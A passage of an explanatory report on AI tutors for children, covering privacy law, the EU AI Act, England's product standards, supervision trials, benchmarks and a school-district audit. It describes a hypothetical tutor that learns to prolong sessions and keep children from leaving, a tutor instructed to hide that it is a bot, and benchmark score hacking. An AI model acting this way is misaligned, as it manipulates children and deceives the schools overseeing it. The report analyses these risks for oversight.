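| The model company generates replies and keeps nothing for itself | The school's | Fairly clear |
| The vendor trains this same tutor | The school's, or possibly the parents' | Unsettled |
| The vendor trains a product for other customers | The parents' | Fairly clear |
| The model company trains its own models | The parents', given separately | Clear |

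Whether a vendor may use children's data to train its tutor is unsettled. The vendor could argue that the school wants a tutor that improves, and that the FTC accepts improvement as a purpose if the vendor discloses it. A parent could reply that the training is commercial, because the vendor owns the improved tutor and will sell it to other districts. Both arguments are reasonable, and the definition that might have decided between them was never adopted. A careful district would settle the question in its contract, which could forbid training, or allow it only for this tutor and only after the vendor has removed names and other identifying details.

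Removing identifying details from chats is harder than removing them from a table of answers. Software can delete a child's name from her account, but it may miss a message saying she is tired because her brother was in hospital. In a small school, that could be enough to identify her.

Suppose the vendor asks the parents for consent, and 400 of the 1,000 agree. The other 600 children must still be able to use the tutor, so the vendor has to keep their chats out of the training data. If it includes them by mistake, an order like the one against Edmodo would cover the whole model, because the vendor built it partly on data it had no permission to use. The vendor therefore needs a record of which chats went into each version of the model. It would also need that record if a parent later withdrew consent.

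The 400 may also differ from the 600. If parents who speak little English or work long hours are less likely to return the form, the vendor will have fewer chats from their children. A tutor trained on the chats it does have may then interpret what those children say less accurately. The district could reduce the problem by translating the form and following up with families who don't reply, but it shouldn't treat a missing reply as consent.

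The vendor can make some improvements without keeping the chats. To find out which hint works best after a wrong answer, it could store two totals for each hint: how often the tutor gave it, and how often the next attempt was right. CK-12 could have learned from such totals that two keyword definitions did no better than no help on its question about cell membranes. The totals would not show whether a hint helped children over a whole session, or why a particular child was confused. But the vendor could keep them for years without keeping anything a child wrote.

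## Legal limits on what a tutor may infer and aim for

Privacy law mostly regulates which data a vendor may hold. A vendor can have valid consent, delete every record on time, and still use a child's answers to label her as bored or to keep her in the app longer. Fewer rules limit what a tutor may infer about a child or what goals it may pursue, and several of those rules are voluntary or not yet in force.

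### Emotion and attention detectors

Some developers claim their software can detect boredom, anxiety or attention from a student's face, voice, eye movements or typing rhythm. A tutor that used it could change the exercise whenever a child's attention seemed to drift.

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to schools as well as vendors, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* count inferring students' interest and attention as a breach. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also gives attention monitoring as an example in *Prohibited practices*.

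One reason for the ban is doubt that the detectors work. The Act's preamble cites their "limited reliability" and notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. A girl who frowns at 1/2 + 1/3 may be annoyed, or she may be concentrating. Vendors' accuracy figures can also mislead. If children pay attention 80% of the time, software that always reports "attentive" is 80% accurate without detecting anything.

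The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. The guidelines' examples lead to some fine distinctions:

| What the tutor does | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Infers boredom from a webcam image of her face | Yes |
| Infers frustration from the rhythm of her typing | Yes |
| Infers frustration from the words she types | No, because text is not biometric data |
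| Tracks her eyes during a test to see if she is reading notes | No, unless it also infers emotions |
| Detects that she is tired | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Infers emotions from her voice in a language app she chose at home | No, unless her school requires the app |

A chatbot tutor may therefore infer that a girl is upset from typed words such as "i hate this", but not from how her voice sounds. The distinction has some logic, since she chooses her words and can't easily control her voice. But a wrong inference would affect her lessons the same way whether it came from her words or her voice.

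The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. They can cover software that assists a student with autism, but not software for monitoring students' well-being or motivation, or for detecting depression.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* identifies two unsettled questions. One is whether the ban covers a product that detects emotions only as a secondary function, as a tutor's speech recognition might. The other is which definition of biometric data applies. The GDPR's definition includes only data that can identify a person, so under it the ban would not cover many detectors. The Commission prefers the AI Act's broader definition, but its guidelines don't bind the courts.

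### The learner model as a high-risk system

The AI Act allows a tutor to estimate what a child knows, but it classes some systems that do so as "high-risk", which gives them extra duties. This category covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning. That is close to a definition of an adaptive tutor in a school. The category also covers systems that assess what level of education someone should receive, which could include a diagnostic test that places a sixth grader two years behind.

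A system on the list can avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, this exemption is not available to systems that profile people, and a learner model probably does. Having a teacher approve each decision would not help either, because the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat human involvement as a duty for high-risk systems, not a way to avoid the label, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*. A chatbot that answers questions without modelling the child has a better case for falling outside the list.

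The vendor of a high-risk tutor must assess and reduce its risks, including risks to under-18s. It must check its training data, keep logs, state how accurate the system is and make human oversight possible. If the tutor keeps learning after release, the vendor must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a tutor that underestimates a child may withhold the harder questions that could correct its estimate. Schools must assign competent people to oversee the tutor, and must tell students when it helps to make decisions about them.

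The duty to state accuracy may achieve little, because a learner model can predict answers well and still lead to poor decisions about when to stop practice. The vendor must also describe "what the system is designed to optimise for" in its technical documentation, which is more useful because it puts the tutor's goal in writing. Authorities can demand this documentation, but parents have no general right to see it.

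None of these duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A tutor on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling it to new schools. Replacing the tutor's language model would probably count as a significant change, but correcting the guess rate for one exercise probably would not. The Act as adopted in 2024 also set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include state schools. The postponement does not affect the ban on inferring emotions.

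### Profiling children under the GDPR

The GDPR already applies to these estimates. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as performance, interests or behaviour. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble adds that such a decision "should not concern a child". European privacy authorities concluded in 2018 guidance that this is not an absolute ban, but advised organisations not to rely on the article's exceptions for children unless necessary.

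Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It fits tutoring badly because a tutor's choices are small and add up. Putting a girl in a lower mathematics group for a year might be a significant decision, but choosing her next fraction exercise hardly is. Yet if the tutor keeps her on halves and quarters for a month, the exercises together determine what she learns, even though none has a significant effect alone. A decision also falls outside the article if a teacher reviews the tutor's recommendation and has real power to change it.

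Her family also has rights that apply regardless of how significant a decision is. They can ask for a copy of her personal data, including the tutor's estimates of her, and challenge any inaccurate data. But it would be hard to prove that an estimate of 0.3 is inaccurate, because it is a probability and one good test result would not refute it.

### The American proposal on engagement

Rules about a tutor's goal are rarer than rules about its inferences. The FTC came close to adopting one for American children under 13. COPPA lets companies use some data without a parent's consent for limited purposes, such as using a device identifier to keep a service running. In January 2024 the FTC proposed requiring a parent's consent before companies use such data to maximise children's engagement. FKKS's *FTC Finalizes COPPA Rule*, a law firm's summary, gives the example of push notifications that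 nudge a child to return.

Companies objected that the wording was too broad and would also restrict helpful prompts, such as homework reminders. The FTC left the change out of its 2025 amendments. It can still use its general power against unfair or deceptive practices, but a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Taking a child through fractions needlessly slowly for an hour would probably not qualify. Deception might be easier to show, for example if a vendor advertised learning gains but had evidence only of how long children used the product.

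The proposal would have done little to limit tutors. It would have allowed the goal with a parent's permission, and a parent asked to approve "personalised reminders" can't tell whether the software rewards learning or time spent using it.

### Nudging, well-being and monitoring in the UK and India

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, has expected companies to follow its Children's Code since September 2021. The code covers online services that under-18s are likely to use. Under its standard on nudging, a company must not nudge children into giving unnecessary data or weakening their privacy settings. The standard has no explicit rule about nudging them to do more sums, although the ICO's 2019 draft had included nudges to extend use.

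Under the code's standard on "detrimental use", companies must not use children's data in ways that evidence shows are bad for children's well-being, or that go against government advice. In explaining the standard, the ICO warns against using personal data to give children incentives to stay engaged, such as personalised in-game advantages in return for longer play.

Whether the ICO's Children's Code covers a tutor depends on who decides how to use the data. The code applies to a mathematics app that a company offers directly to families. According to the ICO, it does not apply to a tutor that a school provides if the vendor only follows the school's instructions, but it does if the vendor also uses the data for its own purposes, such as developing products. A vendor that restricts its own use of children's data can therefore fall outside the code's limits on engagement.

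India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is stricter as written. It forbids companies to track children or monitor their behaviour, even with a parent's consent, and it counts everyone under 18 as a child. Read literally, this ban would stop a company's AI tutor from recording how often a girl asks for hints at home, even to teach her better. The Act also forbids using data in any way that is likely to harm a child's well-being.

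Rules India issued in November 2025 exempt educational institutions from the ban on monitoring children when the monitoring is for the institution's own educational activities or for safety. The well-being rule still applies to them. These duties start in May 2027, according to the timetable published with the rules. A school could therefore use a tutor that a company might not be allowed to sell to parents, regardless of the tutor's goal.

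### England's standards for AI products

The most specific rules about a tutor's behaviour are in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product standards for England. The department first published them in January 2025. On 19 January 2026 it added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

Under the standards, a product should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. It should start with hints and show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers how often students ask it to do their thinking. In the Turkish trial, GPT Base would not have met these expectations, and GPT Tutor would have come much closer. The limit on worked examples may be too strict for beginners who need to see one first, because the standards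 allow exceptions only in "specific cases".

Several other provisions concern engagement and attachment:

- Sessions have time limits, and only a teacher or administrator can override the hard limit.
- The product does not change how it responds when a child tries to leave, or keep asking questions without a clear teaching purpose.
- It does not flatter students or tell them that their classmates have already finished.
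- It avoids names, characters and phrases such as "I think" that suggest a person, except in short role-plays with a teaching purpose.
- Its makers do not design interactions "to prolong use" for engagement or revenue.

The talking cartoon teacher in Goblins would probably break the rule on characters.

Under the standards, products should also look for signs of distress, including negative emotional language, late-night use and repeated refusal to end a session. A vendor could do this and still comply with the EU's ban on inferring emotions by using what a child types and when she logs in, but not her face or voice.

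The standards are not law and carry no fines of their own. In *Primary Education*, Bailey (2026), an education minister, told Parliament that they set out what products "should meet to be considered safe for use in education". When they were published, Davies (2026) suspected in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many tools in schools did not yet meet them. The standards cover only generative AI, so they do not apply to a tutor that uses Bayesian knowledge tracing to pick ready-made fraction sums.

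### A careful vendor that maximises minutes

Suppose a company sells schools a chatbot tutor for fractions. The tutor has no camera and shows no advertisements. The company records only typed messages, answers and response times, deletes them after a year, and doesn't train other products on them. But it trained the tutor to maximise minutes of use, and the tutor has learned to set easy sums that take a long time and to ask one more question whenever a child says goodbye.

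Data law could prevent a vendor from prolonging sessions just to make its usage figures look good, because that would serve the vendor's own commercial purpose, which the school cannot authorise. But if the contract lets the vendor use the data "to increase practice time", many schools would accept that as an educational purpose, and the tutor would then satisfy the data rules.

| Rule | Does the tutor break it? |
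|---|---|
| COPPA | No |
| The FTC's general power | Only if the tutor causes substantial injury or the vendor deceives people |
| EU ban on inferring emotions | No |
| EU bans on manipulating people and exploiting children | Probably not |
| GDPR limit on automated decisions | Probably not |
| UK Children's Code | Probably doesn't apply |
| India's Act, in a school | Probably not, once its duties start |
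| England's product standards | Yes |

The EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation are the strongest laws on this list that might apply. The AI Act forbids systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities and distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, even if the vendor didn't intend this. The European Commission notes that software can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, and cites Skalse and colleagues' work on reward hacking.

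Significant harm is difficult to show. The Commission gives the example of a game that uses unpredictable, personalised rewards to encourage compulsive play, and lists poor academic performance among the possible consequences. But it distinguishes such designs from legitimate efforts to engage users, and says that systems that support children's learning are generally acceptable. Wasting a few hours of a child's time on easy sums would probably not count as significant harm. The case would be much stronger if the tutor had learned to offer unpredictable prizes that kept children up at night.

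Only England's standards clearly forbid this tutor's design and the extra question it asks when a pupil says goodbye. The vendor would face no penalty under them, but a school could write them into its contract or refuse to buy the tutor. If the vendor also used English pupils' data to develop its products, the Children's Code would apply. The ICO could then argue that prolonging use went against government advice, which would give the department's voluntary standard some legal force.

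From December 2027, a vendor that designs a new tutor to maximise minutes of use will have to record that goal in its documentation under the EU's AI Act. An authority could read the documentation, but the Act does not forbid the goal. The vendor would have to change the tutor only if the vendor's own risk assessment or the authority's review revealed an unacceptable risk to children's health, safety or fundamental rights. Those rights include education, so an authority could argue that a tutor that wastes lesson time puts the right to education at risk.

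## Checking a tutor: teachers, independent tests and audits

A vendor can sincerely describe a fractions tutor as built for learning while the software rewards something else. A school can check by having people supervise the tutor's messages, letting teachers see and change what it does, looking at its benchmark scores, or testing the students. Only testing the students measures learning, but the other checks are quicker and can reveal faults that a test would miss.

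### Approving every message

The British trial of Google's LearnLM used the strictest form of supervision, in which a human tutor had to approve, edit or replace each message the model drafted before the student saw it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes how 17 qualified teachers worked as online tutors on Eedi, a mathematics platform, in May and June 2025. The 165 students were 13 to 15 years old and came from five secondary schools. When they got the first question of a unit wrong, 91 received a prewritten hint and the other 74 entered a chat. The platform chose at random each time whether a human tutor wrote the chat messages or LearnLM drafted them.

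The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, usually to an emoji. When they edited or rewrote a draft, the most common reason (44%) was pacing. LearnLM often kept questioning students who already had the answer and wanted to move on. So a supervisor would probably notice an AI tutor that asks another question whenever a child says goodbye.

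When the tutors later reviewed the drafts they had changed, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. But this review would have missed any error that a tutor had not noticed when approving a message. A school could test its supervisors' attention by planting a few wrong drafts and counting how many they caught. The software would block the planted drafts from reaching students.

Supervisors may also overlook faults in the tutor's design. LearnLM's instructions gave it a human name and told it not to reveal that it was a bot, practices that England's later product standards would discourage. However, the students knew that their tutors might use AI.

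The learning results depended heavily on when the platform measured them:

| Help after a wrong answer | Right on the next attempt | Right on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Human tutors beat the hints by 26 percentage points on the immediate retry, but by only about 5 points on the next unit. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next unit was 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so LearnLM may have been slightly worse. Students answered the next unit's question on the same day, so the trial did not measure what they remembered later. It also can't show whether students came to depend on LearnLM, because the same students alternated between the two kinds of tutor. The trial did not test LearnLM without a supervisor.

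Supervision this close is expensive. In a small simulation after the trial, tutors with LearnLM handled 3.5 chats at once instead of 2.3, but each chat took longer. The estimated cost per session fell only from £1.00 to £0.86, with less than half a penny of the £0.86 going to the AI. Checking a sample of messages afterwards would cost far less, but children would see any mistakes before the checkers did.

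In another arrangement, a human tutor stays in charge and the AI suggests replies. FutureEd's *Research Notes* describes a trial of one such tool, Tutor CoPilot, with 1,000 elementary-school students. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain reached 9 points with less experienced or lower-rated tutors. The tool costs about $20 per tutor, on top of the tutor's pay.

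### Approaching weaker students first

A school could instead let the software teach and have people help the students who need them most. In *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied this at an American middle school where 635 students practised mathematics on IXL, an adaptive program. The students used it without tutors in the autumn. In the spring, university students joined as tutors by video twice a week. They approached students who had scored below their grade's median on the previous state test, and spent about seven and a half minutes with each per session. Students at or above the median got help only if they asked.

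Among the 287 students closest to the median, growth on a standardised test rose from about 1.3 times the national norm in the autumn to 1.9 times in the spring. There was no comparison group without human tutors in the spring, so something else may have caused part of the rise. Growth also varied widely by grade. Average scores rose 13 points in grade 5, where 4 is typical, but only 3 in grade 6.

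Which group improved more depended on whether progress was measured by the program's own records or by the standardised test. Across all students, those whom tutors approached became proficient in about five more skills in the spring than in the autumn, compared with eight more for those offered help on request. On the test, the approached students' growth improved by about two-thirds of the national norm, while the other group's growth fell slightly. A school that looked only at skills would have concluded that help on request worked better.

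Weaker students may have been catching up anyway, so the test results don't prove the opposite. Gurung and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of help close to the median, where the two groups were most alike.

### What teachers can see and change

Many AI tutors provide a dashboard because a teacher with 25 students can't read every chat. According to The Hechinger Report, researchers have found it difficult to prove that this data improves learning. One of the better tests used Lumilo, smart glasses that show teachers live information about students' learning and behaviour (Holstein and Aleven, 2021, *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*). In an experiment with 286 middle-school students, classes learned more when teachers had this information than when they had only basic monitoring or no glasses.

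According to the education magazine Tes, the information seemed to draw teachers towards students with lower starting scores. Students also gamed the software less even when the glasses showed only basic data, perhaps because they knew the teacher was watching. But a dashboard can pass on the learner model's mistakes. If the software records that a girl can add fractions after three lucky guesses, her teacher will see no warning.

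Designers of chatbot dashboards also have to decide how much of a conversation to show. The six instructors in *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) rated AI-written summaries of chats 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness. Some objected that the summaries were hard to check because they could not see the student's exact words or the AI's full replies. Full transcripts would let them check, but would take longer to read and expose more of what a child has written. Teachers interviewed for *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) wanted to know who was struggling and what students understood, not just whether they were using the chatbot.

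Some systems also let teachers change what the tutor does. *ClassAid* (2026), a system for programming lessons, lets an instructor choose how the AI helps the whole class or one student. It also alerts the instructor when a student dislikes three pieces of feedback on one task. The student may have received bad advice, or good advice that withheld the answer.

Teachers can also assign the problems themselves, as they did in the Goblins study. This prevents a tutor trained to maximise minutes from choosing long, easy sums, but the tutor still controls the help within each problem. Assigning problems also takes teachers' time.

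Students could check the tutor too, if it showed them its estimates and let them object. Suppose a tutor estimates a 0.3 chance that a girl knows how to add fractions, and she thinks that is wrong. The tutor could offer her two new sums with typed answers and no hints. If the guess rate for typed answers is 0.05 and the other values are the same as before, two right answers would raise the estimate to 0.99, enough to pass her. The challenge would take a few minutes, and a child who couldn't add fractions would rarely pass it by luck.

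Letting students challenge a tutor's estimates of what they know would mostly correct estimates that are too low. A child the tutor has passed too early has little reason to complain, and may not realise there is a problem. Her teacher would have to raise the objection, which is easier if the tutor shows the answers each estimate is based on. The Lumilo experiment supports giving teachers this kind of information, but it did not test letting students challenge the estimates.

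### What benchmarks score

A benchmark gives every tutor the same tasks and scores the results automatically, so a school or developer can compare tutors before any child uses them. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) has seven tasks. In five, a model must solve word problems, break solutions into guiding questions, judge whether a student's work is right, find the first mistake, and reach the correct answer despite a student's error. In the other two, it writes a tutor's next reply, once with a simple prompt and once with detailed teaching instructions.

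A separate scoring model compares each reply with a human teacher's. The researchers trained it on pairs of replies in which the better one asked a useful question or gave a hint, and the worse one gave away part of the solution. In 482 test pairs, it ranked an expert's reply above a novice's 84% of the time. The benchmark showed that a model can solve problems well but teach poorly. One mathematics model solved 88% of the problems, but the scoring model rated its replies above the teacher's only 6% of the time.

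A tutor could score well by asking questions even when a child needs an explanation. Macina and colleagues themselves warn that developers could end up with models that hack the score. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend publishing whatever output would score highest, so that others can judge whether it is good teaching. They also suggest testing a tutor on pairs of cases that differ in one fact about the student, and scoring how its decision changes.

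TutorMoments, from Zhang, Ross and colleagues' *When Help is Unhelpful*, is meant to measure whether a tutor's help suits the moment. Twenty-seven experienced teachers marked important decisions in transcripts of real mathematics tutoring with children in grades 2 to 7. At 520 of these points, a language model took over as tutor and wrote three messages to a simulated student. Another model then judged whether the tutor had given support when the teachers thought the child needed it, asked for harder thinking when the child was ready, and avoided helping too much.

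| Tutor | Gave support when appropriate | Asked for harder thinking when appropriate | Avoided too much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutors in the transcripts | 46% | 18% | 50% |
| GPT 5.5, plain prompt | 27% | 5% | 17% |
| GPT 5.5, detailed prompt | 77% | 53% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt | 62% | 21% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, detailed prompt | 86% | 83% | 90% |

All seven models tested did much better with the detailed prompt, which explained when to help and when to challenge. A school should therefore ask a vendor how the finished product scored with its actual instructions, because the underlying model's score may be very different. *TutorMoments* (2026), a summary from Ai2, the research institute behind the benchmark, warns against concluding that AI tutors outperform teachers. The human scores look poor partly because the teachers had picked out moments where the tutoring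 could have gone better.

TutorMoments also has a loophole, because a tutor can earn credit in both kinds of moment by always giving some support and always asking for an explanation. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how differently each tutor acted in the two kinds of moment. With the detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.8's score for harder thinking quadrupled, but this second measure hardly changed. The model may have been asking for more explanations everywhere instead of adapting to the student.

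Claude Opus 4.8 was also the judge, and models can favour their own work. When tested against the teachers' notes, it recognised only 55% of the requests for harder thinking that the teachers had described. When several teachers judged whether a moment called for support or for a challenge, they were unanimous only about two-thirds of the time.

Benchmarks are easy to rerun after an update, so they are useful for finding tutors that have become worse. But *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* warns against treating a model's rating, a simulated student's progress and a real student's later test as interchangeable evidence. *StudentBench* (2026) gave real students unaided tests after live tutoring and found equal gains from AI and human tutors on material for the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school. Such tests are much better evidence than ratings, but they take more time, and results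 on GRE material are weak evidence about ten-year-olds.

### Whether students act on the advice

A vendor can also learn from what students do after receiving feedback. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, analysed 10,235 programs that university students submitted in an introductory course, together with an AI tutor's feedback. A language model compared each program with the student's next attempt. It judged which sentences of the feedback had influenced the changes, and whether the student had applied them correctly. If a student acted on three of four sentences and applied two of those three correctly, the feedback scored 75% for use and 67% for success.

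The researchers compared two versions of the tutor from different years. Both scored well on teaching quality. The first identified the student's mistake in 94% of its messages and the second in 98%. The versions differed more in how often students used the feedback, which was 9 to 21 percentage points higher with the second version on every assignment. Students' success improved clearly on the first two assignments but not on the last three.

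Students succeeded more often when the tutor broke the rules of good teaching by revealing the answer. With the first version, they correctly applied 68% of the advice they used if the tutor had revealed the answer, and 51% if it had not. With the second, the figures were 79% and 53%. Rewarding a tutor for success would therefore encourage it to give answers away.

Niousha and colleagues argue that use and success are better than quality ratings at predicting whether students find feedback helpful. But on the usual measure of fit, both sets of measures explained only about half a percent of the variation. The comparison also involved different students in different years and did not measure learning. The method is still useful for finding advice that students ignore. For example, a fractions tutor could check whether a hint about equal pieces leads children to rewrite 1/2 + 1/3 in sixths.

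### An audit a school district could run

A district can't simply rely on results from elsewhere. NSSA's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a Stanford research brief, concludes that the effect of AI-led tutoring depends as much on how teachers or parents integrate it as on the software's quality. Suppose a district has 8,000 students with accounts on a mathematics program that includes a chatbot tutor. It could find out what the chatbot adds in one term:

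1. Draw a random sample of students, including those who rarely log in, and collect their latest mathematics scores.
2. Have the software give a random half of them the full program, and the other half the same program with written hints in place of the chatbot, a comparison that the Khanmigo trial lacked.
3. Decide in advance which result would lead the district to keep the chatbot or drop it.
4. After ten weeks of normal use, wait a month and give both groups the same half-hour test on paper, with questions the vendor has not seen.
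5. Compare everyone in the two groups, whether or not they used the program.

The district needs enough students to detect a realistic effect. Gurung and colleagues cite evaluations of IXL that found gains of 0.08 to 0.13 SD, so 0.1 SD is a sensible target. It would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 54th. The number of students needed in each group is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 − r²) / d²,

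where d is the effect in SDs and r is the correlation between students' earlier scores and their scores on the new test. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

| Effect to detect | Students per group without earlier scores | Students per group if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 392 | 200 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,568 | 800 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,272 | 3,199 |

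Using students' earlier scores nearly halves the number of test results the district would need, to about 1,600, because those scores account for much of the difference between students that has nothing to do with the chatbot. If a tenth of students missed the test, as in the NUMI experiment, the district would need to start with about 1,780 students.

The trial would need many more students if whole classes had to share one version, since classmates have the same teacher and tend to score alike. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.05 between classmates' scores after allowing for earlier scores, the total would be 2.2 times as large, or about 141 classes. Assigning students individually avoids this increase, but some in the group without the chatbot may look at a neighbour's screen or use another chatbot at home, which would make the measured effect smaller.

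With 800 results per group, the margin of error is about 0.07 SD either way. The district could interpret the result like this:

| Measured effect of the chatbot | 95% interval | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 SD | 0.05 to 0.19 | It helped |
| 0.05 SD | −0.02 to 0.12 | Unclear, so repeat the audit |
| −0.02 SD | −0.09 to 0.05 | Any gain is probably below 0.1 SD |
| −0.10 SD | −0.17 to −0.03 | It did harm |

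The district should compare these results with the vendor's own figures for the same two groups. If the chatbot raised mastery marks or minutes of use but not test scores, it improved the proxy but not what the test measured.

Measuring effects on subgroups requires more students. If 10% of the sample, or 160 children, were English learners, the audit could reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 SD or larger among them. The district could sample more of them or combine results over several years. It should report the margin of error for each subgroup, because finding no significant harm in a group that small is weak evidence that there was none.

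The main requirements are half an hour of lesson time per student and time to mark the papers. At five minutes a paper, marking would take about 130 hours, or $6,000 at the top rate that Zhang and colleagues paid their teachers. The district would also have to pay someone to write the test and analyse the results. The vendor would have to support both versions and report any change to the model during the term, since the result applies only to the versions students used.

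The audit would not show whether the program is better than ordinary lessons, because both groups use the program. Adding a third group of about 800 students who don't use it would allow that comparison. The test would also not detect any emotional attachment to the tutor.

If the chatbot doesn't help, teachers could look for the reason by reading 150 randomly chosen chats, with names removed. If a fault such as agreeing with wrong answers occurs in 2% of chats, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one example. The district should draw the sample itself, because chats chosen by the vendor, or by software that flags problems, could leave out faults that the vendor or software hadn't detected.
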